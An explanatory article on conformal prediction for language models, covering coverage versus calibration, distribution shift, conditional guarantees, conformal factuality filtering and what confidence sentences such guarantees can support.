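# Can conformal guarantees support confidence statements in natural language when the data shift?

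## What does conformal prediction promise, and what does a confidence statement claim?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns the output of a predictive model into a set of candidate answers. The user picks a tolerable error rate in advance, say 10%, and the method uses a modest number of cases with known answers to build sets that contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. This guarantee holds however the model works and however accurate it is, provided that the known cases and the later ones come from the same process. The idea goes back to discussions in the summer of 1996, which Vovk (2025) recalls in *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction*. The first paper on it was *Learning by Transduction* (Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, 1998).

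Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, write just as fluently when their facts are wrong as when they are right. People who build and use them would therefore like each answer to come with a statement of confidence, such as "I am 90% sure", "this is very likely" or "it is one of these two". A conformal guarantee could support such statements because it is a proved bound on an error rate, but three conditions must hold. The guarantee must still apply to the questions users ask, which may look little like the ones for which the developer had answers. The statement must make the same claim as the guarantee, and listeners must understand it that way. A system can meet one condition and fail another. For example, its sets of candidate answers may include the correct answer exactly 90% of the time, while the accompanying sentence wrongly attaches the 90% to a single answer.

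### How split conformal prediction works

Most applications use split conformal prediction, which trains the model on one set of data and sets the threshold on another. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the procedure as follows.

1. Set aside *n* questions with known answers that the model did not see in training. These are the calibration set.
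2. For each of them, compute a nonconformity score for the correct answer: a number that is high when the answer fits badly with what the model predicts.
3. Sort the *n* scores from smallest to largest and take the ⌈(*n*+1)(1−α)⌉-th as the threshold. Here α is the tolerated error rate, and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new question, score every candidate answer and keep all those at or below the threshold. The answers that remain are the prediction set.

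A common nonconformity score is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the answer. The score for the correct answer is close to 0 if the model gave that answer nearly all its probability, and close to 1 if it gave it almost none. These probabilities are easy to get from a language model for multiple-choice questions. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, took the model's raw scores for the letters A, B, C and D as the next piece of text and rescaled them to sum to 1.

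Suppose a developer has 99 calibration questions and sets α = 0.1. Since ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90, the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. If that score is 0.82, the prediction set includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.18. For a new question, the model gives 0.55 to A, 0.24 to B, 0.15 to C and 0.06 to D, so the scores are 0.45, 0.76, 0.85 and 0.94. Only the scores for A and B are at or below 0.82, so the prediction set is {A, B}. On an easier question, with 0.93 on A, the set would be {A} alone. If the model gave each option a probability of 0.25, all four would be in the set.

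Open questions don't come with a list of options. The usual solution, also used in *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026), is to sample several responses from the model, group those that mean the same thing, and treat each group as a candidate answer. The threshold then works as before. But if none of the sampled responses is right, no threshold can put the right answer in the set.

### Why the guarantee holds for any model

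The proof that these sets contain the correct answer with 90% probability does not depend on the model's accuracy. The correct answer to the new question has a score, even though nobody knows that answer yet. Adding this score to the 99 calibration scores makes 100. If the order of the 100 questions carries no information, the new score has a 1/100 probability of taking each place in the ranking. The prediction set includes the correct answer when its score is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score. This happens when the new score is among the 90 lowest of the 100, which has a probability of 90/100.

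In general, the new score is at or below the *k*-th smallest calibration score with probability *k*/(*n*+1), and choosing *k* = ⌈(*n*+1)(1−α)⌉ makes this at least 1−α. Ties between scores can only push coverage up. Without ties, coverage lies in a narrow band:

1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the correct answer) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(*n*+1)

With 99 calibration questions, the band runs from 90% to 91%. The "+1" in the formula for the rank matters when calibration questions are few. With ten of them, a cut at the ninth smallest score would cover only 9/11 of new cases, about 82%, so the formula moves the cut to the tenth. With fewer than nine, the formula gives a rank higher than the number of scores, and only a set containing every possible answer keeps the 90% guarantee.

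The condition that the order carries no information is called exchangeability. It means that reordering the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint probability. This is slightly weaker than the usual assumption that all cases are independent draws from one distribution. If a developer shuffles a file of user questions, labels the first 99 and applies the threshold to the next one, the shuffle makes the cases exchangeable. If the developer instead labels January's questions and applies the threshold in June, there is no shuffle to guarantee exchangeability. In their survey *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing*, Campos, Farinhas and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic for many language tasks, including most text generation, where each word depends on the words before it.

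Even with exchangeability, the 90% is an average over all questions and all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. This is called marginal coverage, as opposed to conditional coverage, which would hold within a particular group of questions or for a single question.

The guarantee holds for any model, but a bad model produces large sets. A model that gives correct answers low probabilities has high calibration scores, which raise the threshold so that many wrong answers are included too. Angelopoulos and Bates consider the extreme case, in which the scores are pure noise. The sets are then random selections from the possible answers, large enough to contain the right one at the chosen rate. On four-option questions at 90% coverage, the guarantee would still hold, but the sets would be nearly worthless because each option would be included nine times out of ten whether or not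 it was right. The average set would hold 3.6 of the four options.

Real models fall between that and perfection. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from 2024, on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions. Sets with 95% coverage held about 2.6 of the four options on average. A stronger model would produce smaller sets, but maintaining coverage would still require larger sets where the model is less accurate. Kumar and colleagues saw this when they ran an older model, LLaMA-13B, on 16 MMLU subjects, with a separate threshold for each and a target of 90%. Coverage met the target in every subject, but the sets were large for harder subjects such as formal logic and college chemistry and small for easier ones such as marketing.

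### Kinds of confidence statement

A chatbot's users see sentences about confidence, not mathematical prediction sets. These sentences fall into five kinds that make different claims.

The plainest confidence statement puts a number on one answer, such as "I am 90% sure that it is A." Read literally, this means that nine in ten of the answers the system labels this way should be right.

A phrase such as "likely" also expresses a level of confidence, but less precisely. The prompts in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) include "perhaps", "there's a chance", "I'm fairly sure" and "my tentative answer is" among the expressions to look for. To connect phrases with numbers, *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) relies on a meta-analysis of how people read 35 expressions, from "impossible" to "definite".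 Averages of that kind hide some disagreement between readers. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) gives examples of sentences that five people each rated for confidence from 0 to 100. One sentence with "if I recall correctly" and "might" received ratings from 45 to 65. An unhedged statement about where two people first met received 70 to 85. So a statement without a hedge also conveys a level of confidence, which these five readers rated well below certainty.

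The most direct way to put a prediction set into words is to list its members, as in "it is C or D". The list need not go to the user. *Prune 'n Predict* (2025) returns a set such as {C, D} to the language model as a shorter multiple-choice question, and the model picks one of the two. The final answer reads better, but the coverage guarantee for the set does not apply to the model's choice from it.

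A system can express uncertainty by giving a less specific answer. If it is unsure whether a town dates from 1853 or 1857, it can reply that the town dates from the 1850s, which is true if any of those ten years is right. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) develops this approach and finds that a model can answer two sets of factual questions more accurately by being less specific. An answer such as "the 1850s" contains no word of doubt, so a reader may not notice that it expresses uncertainty.

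The last kind is a refusal, such as "I cannot say." A conformal set can amount to a refusal if it is empty, because no answer scores well enough, or if it contains every option, which tells the user nothing. One of the scores in the MMLU comparison comes close to either answering or refusing. Its sets had an average size of 2.63, and 54% of them held more than one option, which is only possible if practically all of that 54% held all four.

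Angelopoulos and Bates describe a more deliberate rule, which rejects any input that looks too different from ordinary ones and returns a prediction set for the rest. The developer can limit wrongful rejections to, for instance, 5% of ordinary inputs while holding coverage at 90% among the ordinary inputs that the rule accepts. Neither figure limits how many strange inputs the rule accepts. Listeners also may not take a refusal at face value. When the five raters scored a sentence that declined to confirm a date, they gave it between 25 and 45 points out of 100.

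### Coverage of a set and calibration of a number

When people ask whether "90% sure" is trustworthy, they usually have in mind a property other than coverage, namely probability calibration. A system has it if, among the statements it makes with confidence *p*, a share *p* are true. In the notation of Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, a model *f* that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome *Y* is perfectly calibrated when P(*Y* = 1 | *f*(*X*)) = *f*(*X*). (The word "calibration" is unfortunate here, because a conformal calibration set serves to fix a threshold and does nothing to make the model's probabilities accurate.)

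Under coverage, the rate stays at 90% for every question and the number of answers varies, whereas under probability calibration there is always one answer and the stated probability varies. In the worked example, the prediction set was {A, B} and the model's probability for A was 0.55. Neither the conformal guarantee nor the model's own probability would support "I am 90% sure that it is A". "It is A or B", from a procedure that is right in 90% of cases, is much closer to what the rank argument establishes.

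Gammerman and colleagues, who invented the method, did attach a confidence to each prediction, but their theorem shows that this number can be far from a calibrated probability. They give each prediction an "incertitude" μ and define confidence as 1 − μ. They explain it through a lottery: a prediction with μ = 0.05 is wrong only if something happens that is as unlikely as winning £20 on a £1 ticket in a fair draw. They prove that the chance of a prediction being wrong *and* having an incertitude of ε or less is at most ε. Suppose that 20 of every 100 predictions have a confidence of 95% or more. The theorem allows 5 of every 100 predictions to be both wrong and in that group, so a quarter of the group could be wrong. If those 20 predictions had calibrated probabilities of 95% or more, we would expect at most one error among them.

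Campos and colleagues describe a similar number that is still in use, 1 minus the p-value of the strongest rival answer. The p-value is roughly the share of calibration cases that fit at least as badly as the rival does. The number is a useful measure of how poorly even the strongest rival fits, but the same caution applies to reading it as the probability that the answer is right.

Neither coverage nor calibration makes a system informative. A model that is right on 70% of questions and attaches "70% sure" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its statements don't help anyone tell a right answer from a wrong one. On four-option questions, a procedure that returns all four options 90% of the time and none otherwise has 90% coverage.

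On real data, too, prediction sets can meet their coverage target while the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated. Kumar and colleagues measured the average gap between LLaMA-13B's probabilities and its accuracy. It ranged from 1% for high school biology to 7% for marketing, and most subjects had sizeable gaps at particular levels of confidence. Marketing nevertheless had some of the smallest prediction sets, and its coverage was on target.

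Calibration is also much harder to guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues give an example in which an event is certain for half of all inputs and impossible for the other half. A model that always answers "50%" is perfectly calibrated. But if its answers change very slightly, so that every input gets its own number between 49.9% and 50.1%, each number belongs to a single input whose outcome is already settled. The average gap between the stated and actual frequency then jumps from zero to about one half. An analyst who sorted the same statements into two bins, below and above 50%, would find almost no error. Conformal coverage does not have this problem, because the rank argument works for any model and any number of calibration cases. This is a large part of its appeal as a backing for confidence statements, even though coverage is the less natural reading of "90% sure".

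### How the cases in use can differ from the calibration cases

The rank argument holds only if the new score is equally likely to take any of the *n*+1 places. This condition can fail under distribution shift, which is any difference between the process that produces the calibration cases and the process that produces the cases in use. Angelopoulos and colleagues define covariate shift, label shift, and a general case that includes changes in the relation between question and answer. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, add inference-time model shift, in which the data do not change.

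| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example with a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of questions | The relation between a question and its correct answer | A developer calibrates on school biology, and users mostly ask about college chemistry. |
| Label shift | How common each correct answer is | What the inputs with a given answer look like | A model sorts customer messages by type, and after a product recall complaints multiply but read as they always did. |
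| Changed relation between question and answer | The correct answer to a given question | Possibly the mix of questions | Users keep asking who leads a country after an election has brought in someone new. |
| Change in the model or its settings | The probabilities that the model produces | Questions and correct answers | An operator compresses the model to save memory after the developer has set the threshold. |

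Covariate shift can lower coverage even though the system handles each type of question as well as before. Suppose that 80% of the calibration questions are easy and 20% are hard, and that at the chosen threshold the prediction sets contain the right answer for 98% of the easy ones and 58% of the hard ones. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 58% = 90%, as intended. If users then ask 20% easy and 80% hard questions, coverage drops to 66%. If they instead ask a larger share of easy questions than in calibration, coverage rises. Kumar and colleagues observed a smaller drop, to about 83% against a target of 90%, when they set the threshold on high school computer science questions and tested it on business ethics. Giving more weight to the calibration cases most typical of actual use can correct for this sort of shift if the developer knows how the mix has changed.

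A change in the relation between question and answer is harder to deal with. A model that learned last year's facts gives last year's answer a high probability. That answer was correct on last year's calibration questions, so it had a low score. Once the facts change, the model gives the new correct answer a low probability, and that answer drops out of the set. The questions are worded as before, so the change can't be detected from the questions alone.

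Doula and Mühlhäuser call the last row of the table inference-time model shift. The settings they have in mind include quantization, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision, and temperature, which sharpens or flattens its probabilities. In the worked example, with the threshold at 0.82, the probabilities 0.55, 0.24, 0.15 and 0.06 gave the set {A, B}. If an operator later halves the temperature, the same model on the same question produces roughly 0.78, 0.15, 0.06 and 0.01. Only A now reaches the 0.18 needed for inclusion, so if the correct answer is B, the set misses it. The user sees one answer instead of two and would naturally assume that the system had become more certain.

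## Which sentences does the guarantee support when nothing has shifted?

Suppose a developer shuffles the questions, so that the calibration cases and the new ones are exchangeable, and sets the threshold for 90% coverage. The developer can then truthfully tell users, "Sets made this way contain the correct answer 90% of the time." This sentence and the rank argument behind it both describe a procedure. Users would rather know how likely the answer in front of them is to be correct, but the rank argument does not support "I am 90% sure that it is A", even when the prediction set is {A}.

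Given 1,000 questions, the procedure might return a single answer for 600 and a larger set for the other 400. If 85% of the single answers are right and 97.5% of the larger sets contain the correct answer, that makes 510 plus 390, or 900 out of 1,000, so coverage is exactly 90%. But if the system presents every single answer with the words "I am 90% sure", 90 of those 600 answers are wrong, where a calibrated speaker would get 60 wrong. Ninety of the 100 errors fall on the questions where the system looks most certain. A developer who wants to state single answers outright needs a different guarantee that bounds the error rate among the answers the system selects.

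The shortfall can be much larger than five points. If a group makes up a share *s* of all questions, every error could in principle land in that group, so a marginal coverage of 1 − α only ensures this much within it:

coverage within the group ≥ 1 − α/*s*

At 90% marginal coverage, coverage could be as low as 83% for a group with 60% of the questions, 50% for a group with 20%, and zero for a group with 10% or less. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient a range for how far a drug should lower their blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25, if patients under 25 are rare enough.

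Milder versions of this occur in real data. In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) ran the method on 4,601 legitimate and spam emails with a tolerated error rate of 5%. He used 999 emails for calibration and 1,000 for testing, and repeated the experiment with eight random splits. The sets missed the correct label for 5.75% of emails on average, close to the target, but the error rate was 3.6% for legitimate emails and 9.1% for spam.

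### Why no method can promise 90% on every question

Lei and Wasserman (2012) proved in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* that no useful method can guarantee 90% conditional coverage for every question without assumptions about the data. When the outcome is a number, the prediction intervals would have to be infinitely long at practically every input that never recurs. Vovk proved the counterpart for a fixed list of answers. Each answer, right or wrong, would have to be in the set with a probability of at least 90%, so the sets would be no smaller on average than sets built from pure noise.

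The proof compares two worlds. In the first, a procedure usually leaves out answer D for some rare question. The second is identical except that D is the correct answer to that question. Unless the question is in the calibration set, the data look the same in both worlds, so the procedure usually leaves out D in the second world too, where that is a mistake. A guarantee without assumptions has to hold in both worlds, so the procedure must include D at least 90% of the time. The same reasoning applies to A, B and C.

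Strictly, the theorem applies to inputs with probability zero, such as exact measurements. Any given text prompt has some tiny probability of coming up, but this makes little difference. If a prompt has probability *p* and the procedure uses *n* labelled cases, the same reasoning shows that the set must include each answer with probability at least 1 − α − *np*. For a one-in-a-million prompt and 1,000 labelled cases, this is 89.9% instead of 90%. Vovk allows an exception for an input that recurs often, because a developer can then calibrate on that input alone, but few of the prompts people write to a chatbot recur that often.

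Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee would be easier to achieve, namely 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. One crude way is to run the ordinary method at 99.5%. Errors then make up at most 0.5% of all cases, so even if they all fell within one tenth of the population, the error rate in that tenth would be at most 5%. But 99.5% sets are usually far larger than 95% sets. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better, because "every group" includes groups that nobody would think of naming, such as the cases the model predicts worst.

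These theorems do not rule out marginal coverage, as *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) points out. They also allow coverage guarantees for groups that the developer names in advance. Lei and Wasserman proposed dividing the inputs into regions and requiring coverage within each one, which is achievable because cases from the same region keep arriving. Barber and colleagues extended this to overlapping groups, as long as the collection of groups is simple enough for the amount of calibration data. The guarantee can therefore support "For chemistry questions, these sets contain the answer 90% of the time," but not "Whatever you ask, there is a 90% chance that the answer is in this set."

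### How far one calibration set can miss

Even the sentence about the procedure needs a qualification, because its 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. The developer has only one, and the threshold set from it gives the system a particular coverage, which may be above or below 90%.

If the threshold is the *k*-th smallest of *n* scores and there are no ties, this coverage follows a Beta(*k*, *n* + 1 − *k*) distribution, as does the *k*-th smallest of *n* numbers drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. With 99 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the distribution is Beta(90, 10), with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Coverage is below 90% for about 46% of calibration sets and below 85% for about 6%. With 999 questions, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point.

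"About 90% of the time" is therefore a fair description of a system calibrated on 99 questions, but "at least 90% of the time" is true for not much more than half of calibration sets. A developer who wants to say "at least" can use a stricter threshold, which makes the prediction sets larger. Vovk gives an exact formula, based on the binomial distribution, for how strict it has to be. With 99 questions, taking the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th gives a coverage of at least 90% for more than 97% of calibration sets. The developer can then say, "We are 97% confident that these sets contain the correct answer at least 90% of the time." The 97% refers to the random draw of calibration questions, and the 90% refers to the questions that follow.

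### Thresholds for groups of questions

The simplest way to get coverage within named groups is to calibrate each group separately. The rank argument then applies within each group, as it did when Kumar and colleagues set one threshold per exam subject. Vovk did the same for spam and legitimate emails. To decide whether "spam" belonged in a set, he compared its score only with the scores of calibration emails that were spam, and he treated "legitimate" the same way. The error rate went from 3.6% to 5.1% for legitimate emails and from 9.1% to 5.2% for spam.

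He advises having at least about 100 calibration cases in a typical group. With 100 cases, coverage in each group has the 3-point standard deviation calculated above, so a developer with 50 subjects needs about 5,000 labelled questions to reach even this precision.

Separate thresholds do not justify the sentence "I am 90% sure that it is A". In the example with 1,000 questions, the developer could put the questions where the model is most confident into their own group. To raise coverage in that group from 85% to 90%, the developer would have to loosen the threshold to include more answers, and some of the single answers would become pairs. The developer can learn from calibration that the model is right on only 85% of these questions, but calibration doesn't make the model more accurate.

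Separate calibration also requires that no question belongs to two groups, which is awkward for a question about, say, a child's medication. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, found a way around this. They start from the fact that exact conditional coverage at every input is equivalent to the following equation holding for every function *f* of the question:

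E[ *f*(*X*) · ( 1{*Y* is in the set} − (1 − α) ) ] = 0

Here 1{…} equals 1 if the set contains the correct answer *Y* and 0 otherwise. If *f* is 1 for every question, the equation is marginal coverage. If *f* is 1 for chemistry questions and 0 for all others, it is coverage within chemistry. Useful prediction sets can satisfy the equation for a limited family of functions, but not for all functions.

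The threshold then becomes a function of the question. The method fits this function by quantile regression, which estimates a curve with 90% of the scores below it. For each candidate answer to a new question, the method adds that answer's score to the calibration data, refits the curve, and keeps the answer if its score is no higher than the curve at that question. Adding the new case before fitting treats old and new cases symmetrically, as the rank argument requires.

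With some randomization at the boundary, coverage is exactly 1 − α in every group, overlapping or not. Without it, coverage is at least 1 − α and can exceed it by up to

(number of groups) / ( (*n* + 1) × share of questions in the group )

With ten groups and 999 calibration questions, a group with a fifth of all questions has coverage between 90% and 95%. For a group with a twentieth, the formula allows an excess of 20 points, so its sets could be large enough to always contain the answer. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to groups that depend on the answer as well as the question, and its error bound also loosens as groups get smaller.

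### Error levels that vary with the prompt

In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024), the same three statisticians, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, applied the method to conformal factuality, which removes claims from a language model's answer until the chance that any false claim remains is at most α. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, wrote short biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages. Because false claims were hard to detect in these biographies, the researchers allowed up to three in each. With a single threshold, coverage depended on how many people had viewed the subject's page. The conditional method brought coverage to the target for both popular and obscure subjects by removing fewer claims about popular people and more about obscure ones.

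*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports such differences for biographies from the same source. With a single threshold, a target of 80% and no false claims allowed, coverage was 74% for the least viewed subjects and 85% for the most viewed. The advertised 80% would therefore have misled a user who asked about an obscure person.

Cherian and colleagues also let the error level vary between answers. One of their medical prompts asked how often people need a shingles vaccine. To guarantee a 90% probability that nothing false remained, the filter had to delete nearly the whole answer, but at 63% it could keep almost all of it. Their method uses separate data to learn what probability would let the filter keep at least 70% of the claims in a given answer, then calibrates the filter to that probability. The probabilities for medical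 questions ranged from 50% to 85%.

When answers to a chosen group of prompts receive levels between, say, 70% and 80%, the share of them without false claims matches their average level. This is very close to probability calibration, and it comes nearer than any other guarantee in this section to supporting a number attached to an individual answer. "There is a 63% chance that everything in this answer is true" can be read roughly like a weather forecast, meaning that about 63% of similar answers contain no false claims. The number still does not describe this one prompt in isolation, and the match is an average over calibration sets. In tests on 500 questions at a time, repeated over 100 random splits, the issued levels agreed well with the observed frequencies.

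Noh and colleagues object that a varying error level is unsuitable for medicine and law, where an operator wants a fixed guarantee. On the biographies, they compared their own method, which has a fixed target of 90%, with the adaptive method set to keep about as much text. Their method's answers were free of false claims 90% of the time, compared with 72% for the adaptive method. The objection is fair if a system has to meet a standard before anyone may use its output. It is weaker if the system displays a percentage with each answer, since a reader who sees "63%" knows to check the answer but would learn little about vaccines from a nearly empty one.

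### Thresholds that adapt to groups or prompts in 2026

MACI, a method from Noh and colleagues, keeps the error level fixed and sets a separate threshold for each group. Three large open-weight models rate how likely each claim is to be true, and MACI combines their ratings. It then ranks the claims from most to least likely and multiplies their combined ratings together as it goes down the list, stopping when the product falls below the group's threshold. The product estimates the chance that all the claims kept so far are true. On medical questions with a 90% target, MACI kept 50% of the claims. The conditional method of Cherian and colleagues, with its level fixed at 90%, kept 31%, and a single threshold kept 2%. Overall coverage was 90% for all three, so a valid guarantee did not indicate how much text would survive. The per-group guarantee depends on exchangeability, and it failed when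 the researchers made the test questions harder than the calibration questions.

*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) uses a threshold that depends on how difficult a prompt appears to be. For GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced five answers to each problem, and a larger model scored them. The average score was used to measure difficulty. The method applied a strict threshold to easy problems and a loose one to hard problems, and aimed to include at least one correct answer in each set.

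In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) did not use named groups. They trained a small neural network to predict, from a numerical summary of the prompt, how strict the filter should be. They then divided the scores by that prediction and calibrated one threshold on the scaled scores. They used 300 generated texts on each of eight topics, such as cities, films and inventions. The table shows coverage in the worst-served group before and after these changes.

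| Study and task | Groups | Target | Lowest coverage, single threshold | Lowest coverage, adapted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noh and colleagues, medical answers | Three levels of risk of false claims | 80% | 73% | 79% |
| Ye and colleagues, GSM8K | Five levels of difficulty | 95% | 79.9% | 88.5% |
| Ye and colleagues, TriviaQA (general knowledge) | Two groups of prompts | 80% | 65.1% | 65.4% |
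| Rubashevskii and colleagues, texts by Mistral 7B | Eight topics | 80% | 73.3% | 79.0% |
| Rubashevskii and colleagues, texts by Gemma 3 12B | Eight topics | 80% | 65.1% | 77.7% |

In the experiments with eight topics, the average distance between coverage and the target fell from 3.6 to 0.9 percentage points for Mistral and from 6.5 to 0.9 for Gemma, although the method was not given each prompt's topic. But the theorem behind it guarantees only marginal coverage. A developer could report that coverage was close to 80% on all eight topics in testing, but could not guarantee the same for a ninth. Using a separate threshold for each of the eight topics does guarantee coverage on each one, and it reduced the average distance further, to 0.3 points for Mistral and 0.5 for Gemma.

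The results of Ye and colleagues are weaker than one might expect from their theorem. On GSM8K, the worst group remained more than six points short of the target. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers averages weighted by the chosen measure of difficulty, not each of the five levels separately. A threshold learned from difficulty without conformal correction also reached 88.5%, so the gain apparently came from learning what makes a problem hard. On TriviaQA, the method barely improved on a single threshold. The version in the table shortens the list of accepted answers, which can remove the only correct one. A variant that kept the full list and aimed for a stricter level reached 76.3% in the worst group, the same as the uncorrected threshold.

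Adapting the threshold also did little to preserve content in the experiments with eight topics. For Mistral, the filter removed about 82% of the *correct* claims, with or without adaptation, and left fewer than four claims per answer on average. Its score did not separate true claims from false ones well enough to keep more. The models in these experiments are small or old by current standards. A stronger model would make fewer false claims, leaving the filter less to remove, but it would still make more errors on some topics than on others.

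### What counts as correct

In all these guarantees, "correct" means correct according to the calibration labels. These labels come from an answer key for multiple-choice questions, but longer texts require a judgment on every claim. Human judges are expensive, so researchers usually use another language model instead.

In the medical experiments of Cherian and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo both wrote the answers and judged whether a reference answer supported each claim. A language model had also written some of the reference answers. In K-QA, one of the collections they used, 201 of 1,077 questions had answers from physicians. For the biographies, a model compared the claims with passages from Wikipedia. Rubashevskii and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge and had people check 40 of its labels. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.898 out of a maximum of 1.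 Most disagreements were over correct claims that GPT-4o had marked as false.

A judge who is too strict makes the filter remove more than necessary, which leaves the stated rate conservative, but a judge who is too lenient makes the stated rate too high. Suppose the judge would find no false claims in 90% of filtered answers, but has overlooked a false claim in 5% of those. Then only 85.5% of all answers are both approved and free of false claims. More calibration data labelled by the same judge would not reveal the difference.

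The errors that the judge overlooks are also unlikely to be spread evenly. If the judge and the model that wrote the answer learned the same misconception from similar training data, the model will tend to state it confidently and the judge will tend to approve it. The false claims that survive the filter would then be among those that look most certain. Forty hand-checked claims are far too few to rule this out. With labels of this kind, the guarantee supports the sentence "In 90% of answers filtered this way, GPT-4o would find no false claim". A developer who wants to drop the reference to GPT-4o first has to measure how often GPT-4o is wrong about the claims the filter keeps.

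## How can a prediction set be put into words?

For a multiple-choice question, "It is A or B" expresses a prediction set exactly. Free text is harder because there is no list of options, and a short biography can contain dozens of claims, a few of them false. Researchers have extended conformal guarantees to free text by having a system offer several complete answers, delete doubtful claims from one answer, or word an answer more vaguely.

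### Listing several answers

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, had a language model keep writing answers to the same question until the list was likely to contain an acceptable one. Their procedure repeats three steps:

1. The model writes a new answer.
2. The procedure discards the answer if the model gave it too low a probability, or if it closely resembles one already on the list. Otherwise the answer joins the list.
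3. The procedure computes a confidence score for the whole list, such as the highest probability of any answer on it. It stops when the score reaches a threshold, or after 20 attempts.

If every attempt had a known 30% chance of success, the procedure would not need scores. Seven attempts would include at least one acceptable answer 92% of the time. If the chance were 5%, reaching 90% coverage would take 45 attempts, and a limit of 20 attempts would give only 64% coverage. But the chance of success is unknown and varies between questions, so the procedure has to calibrate its thresholds for probability, similarity and confidence in the list.

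Split conformal prediction ranks scores to set a single threshold. To set three at once, Quach and colleagues used Learn-Then-Test, which Angelopoulos, Bates and three colleagues developed in 2021. This method runs a hypothesis test on each combination of thresholds. The developer assumes that the combination's true error rate is above the tolerated rate ε, then calculates how likely it would be to get calibration results at least this good. Suppose that ε is 10% and there are 200 calibration questions. If a combination fails on 10 of them, the assumption looks implausible, because a combination with a true error rate of 10% would fail on 10 or fewer only 0.8% of the time. If it fails on 15, the corresponding probability is 14%, so the developer can't rule out a true error rate above 10%.

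A developer who tests hundreds of combinations will find some that pass by luck. Learn-Then-Test corrects for this and keeps the probability of approving even one bad combination below a chosen level, such as 5%. It can do this by fixing the order of the tests in advance and stopping at the first failure. The developer can then use any approved combination, such as the one that gives the shortest lists. If none passes, the system has to decline the task. The tests require independent draws from one distribution, not just exchangeable cases.

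The guarantee has two parts, like the one from Vovk's stricter threshold: "We are 95% confident that at least 90% of these lists contain an acceptable answer." Quach and colleagues tested it on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and TriviaQA. Averaged over 100 trials, the share of lists without an acceptable answer never exceeded the tolerated rate. On TriviaQA, stopping rules based on the model's probabilities produced lists that were, on average, less than half as long as those produced by taking a fixed number of samples.

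A list of short answers is easy to read, but a list of reports leaves the reader to work out which ones are acceptable. In one example, the first X-ray report wrongly mentions edema (a build-up of fluid), the second wrongly mentions congestion, and the third is acceptable. The guarantee supports telling a doctor "At least one of these three reports is acceptable", but not which one. "Acceptable" here means only that a separate model assigned the generated report the same 14 labels it assigned to a radiologist's report.

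Quach and colleagues therefore added a second calibration, which selects individual sentences and limits the chance that any of the selected sentences is wrong. A reader of the three reports would at least learn which findings to rely on.

### Deleting doubtful claims

A single answer can also represent a whole prediction set, as Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, pointed out. Their idea is that a statement stands for the set of all more specific statements that would make it true. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" stands for a set that includes "Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm, Hodgenville, Kentucky", along with every other birthplace in the state. In their notation, the set for a statement *y* is

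E(*y*) = { *y*′ : *y*′ implies *y* }

A statement can be represented by the set of answers it allows, and it is correct exactly when the true answer is in that set. A conformal guarantee that the set contains the true answer is therefore also a guarantee that the statement is correct. Removing detail from the statement makes the set larger. A statement with no content allows every answer, so it can't be wrong.

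This is the basis of conformal factuality, which works as follows.

1. For each calibration question, a language model writes an answer, splits it into separate claims and gives each claim a confidence score.
2. A judge marks each claim as true or false.
3. For each answer, the developer finds the lowest cut-off that removes all the false claims, which lies just above the highest score of any false claim.
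4. The developer sorts the *n* cut-offs and takes the ⌈(*n*+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold.
5. For a new question, the system removes every claim that scores below the threshold and merges the remaining claims into a text.

Suppose an answer about Lincoln includes the claims that he was the 16th president (score 0.95) and that he was born in Idaho (score 0.40). The cut-off for this answer is just above 0.40, which removes the false claim about Idaho. The rank argument implies that the new answer's cut-off is no higher than the threshold with probability at least 1−α. When this holds, no false claim remains.

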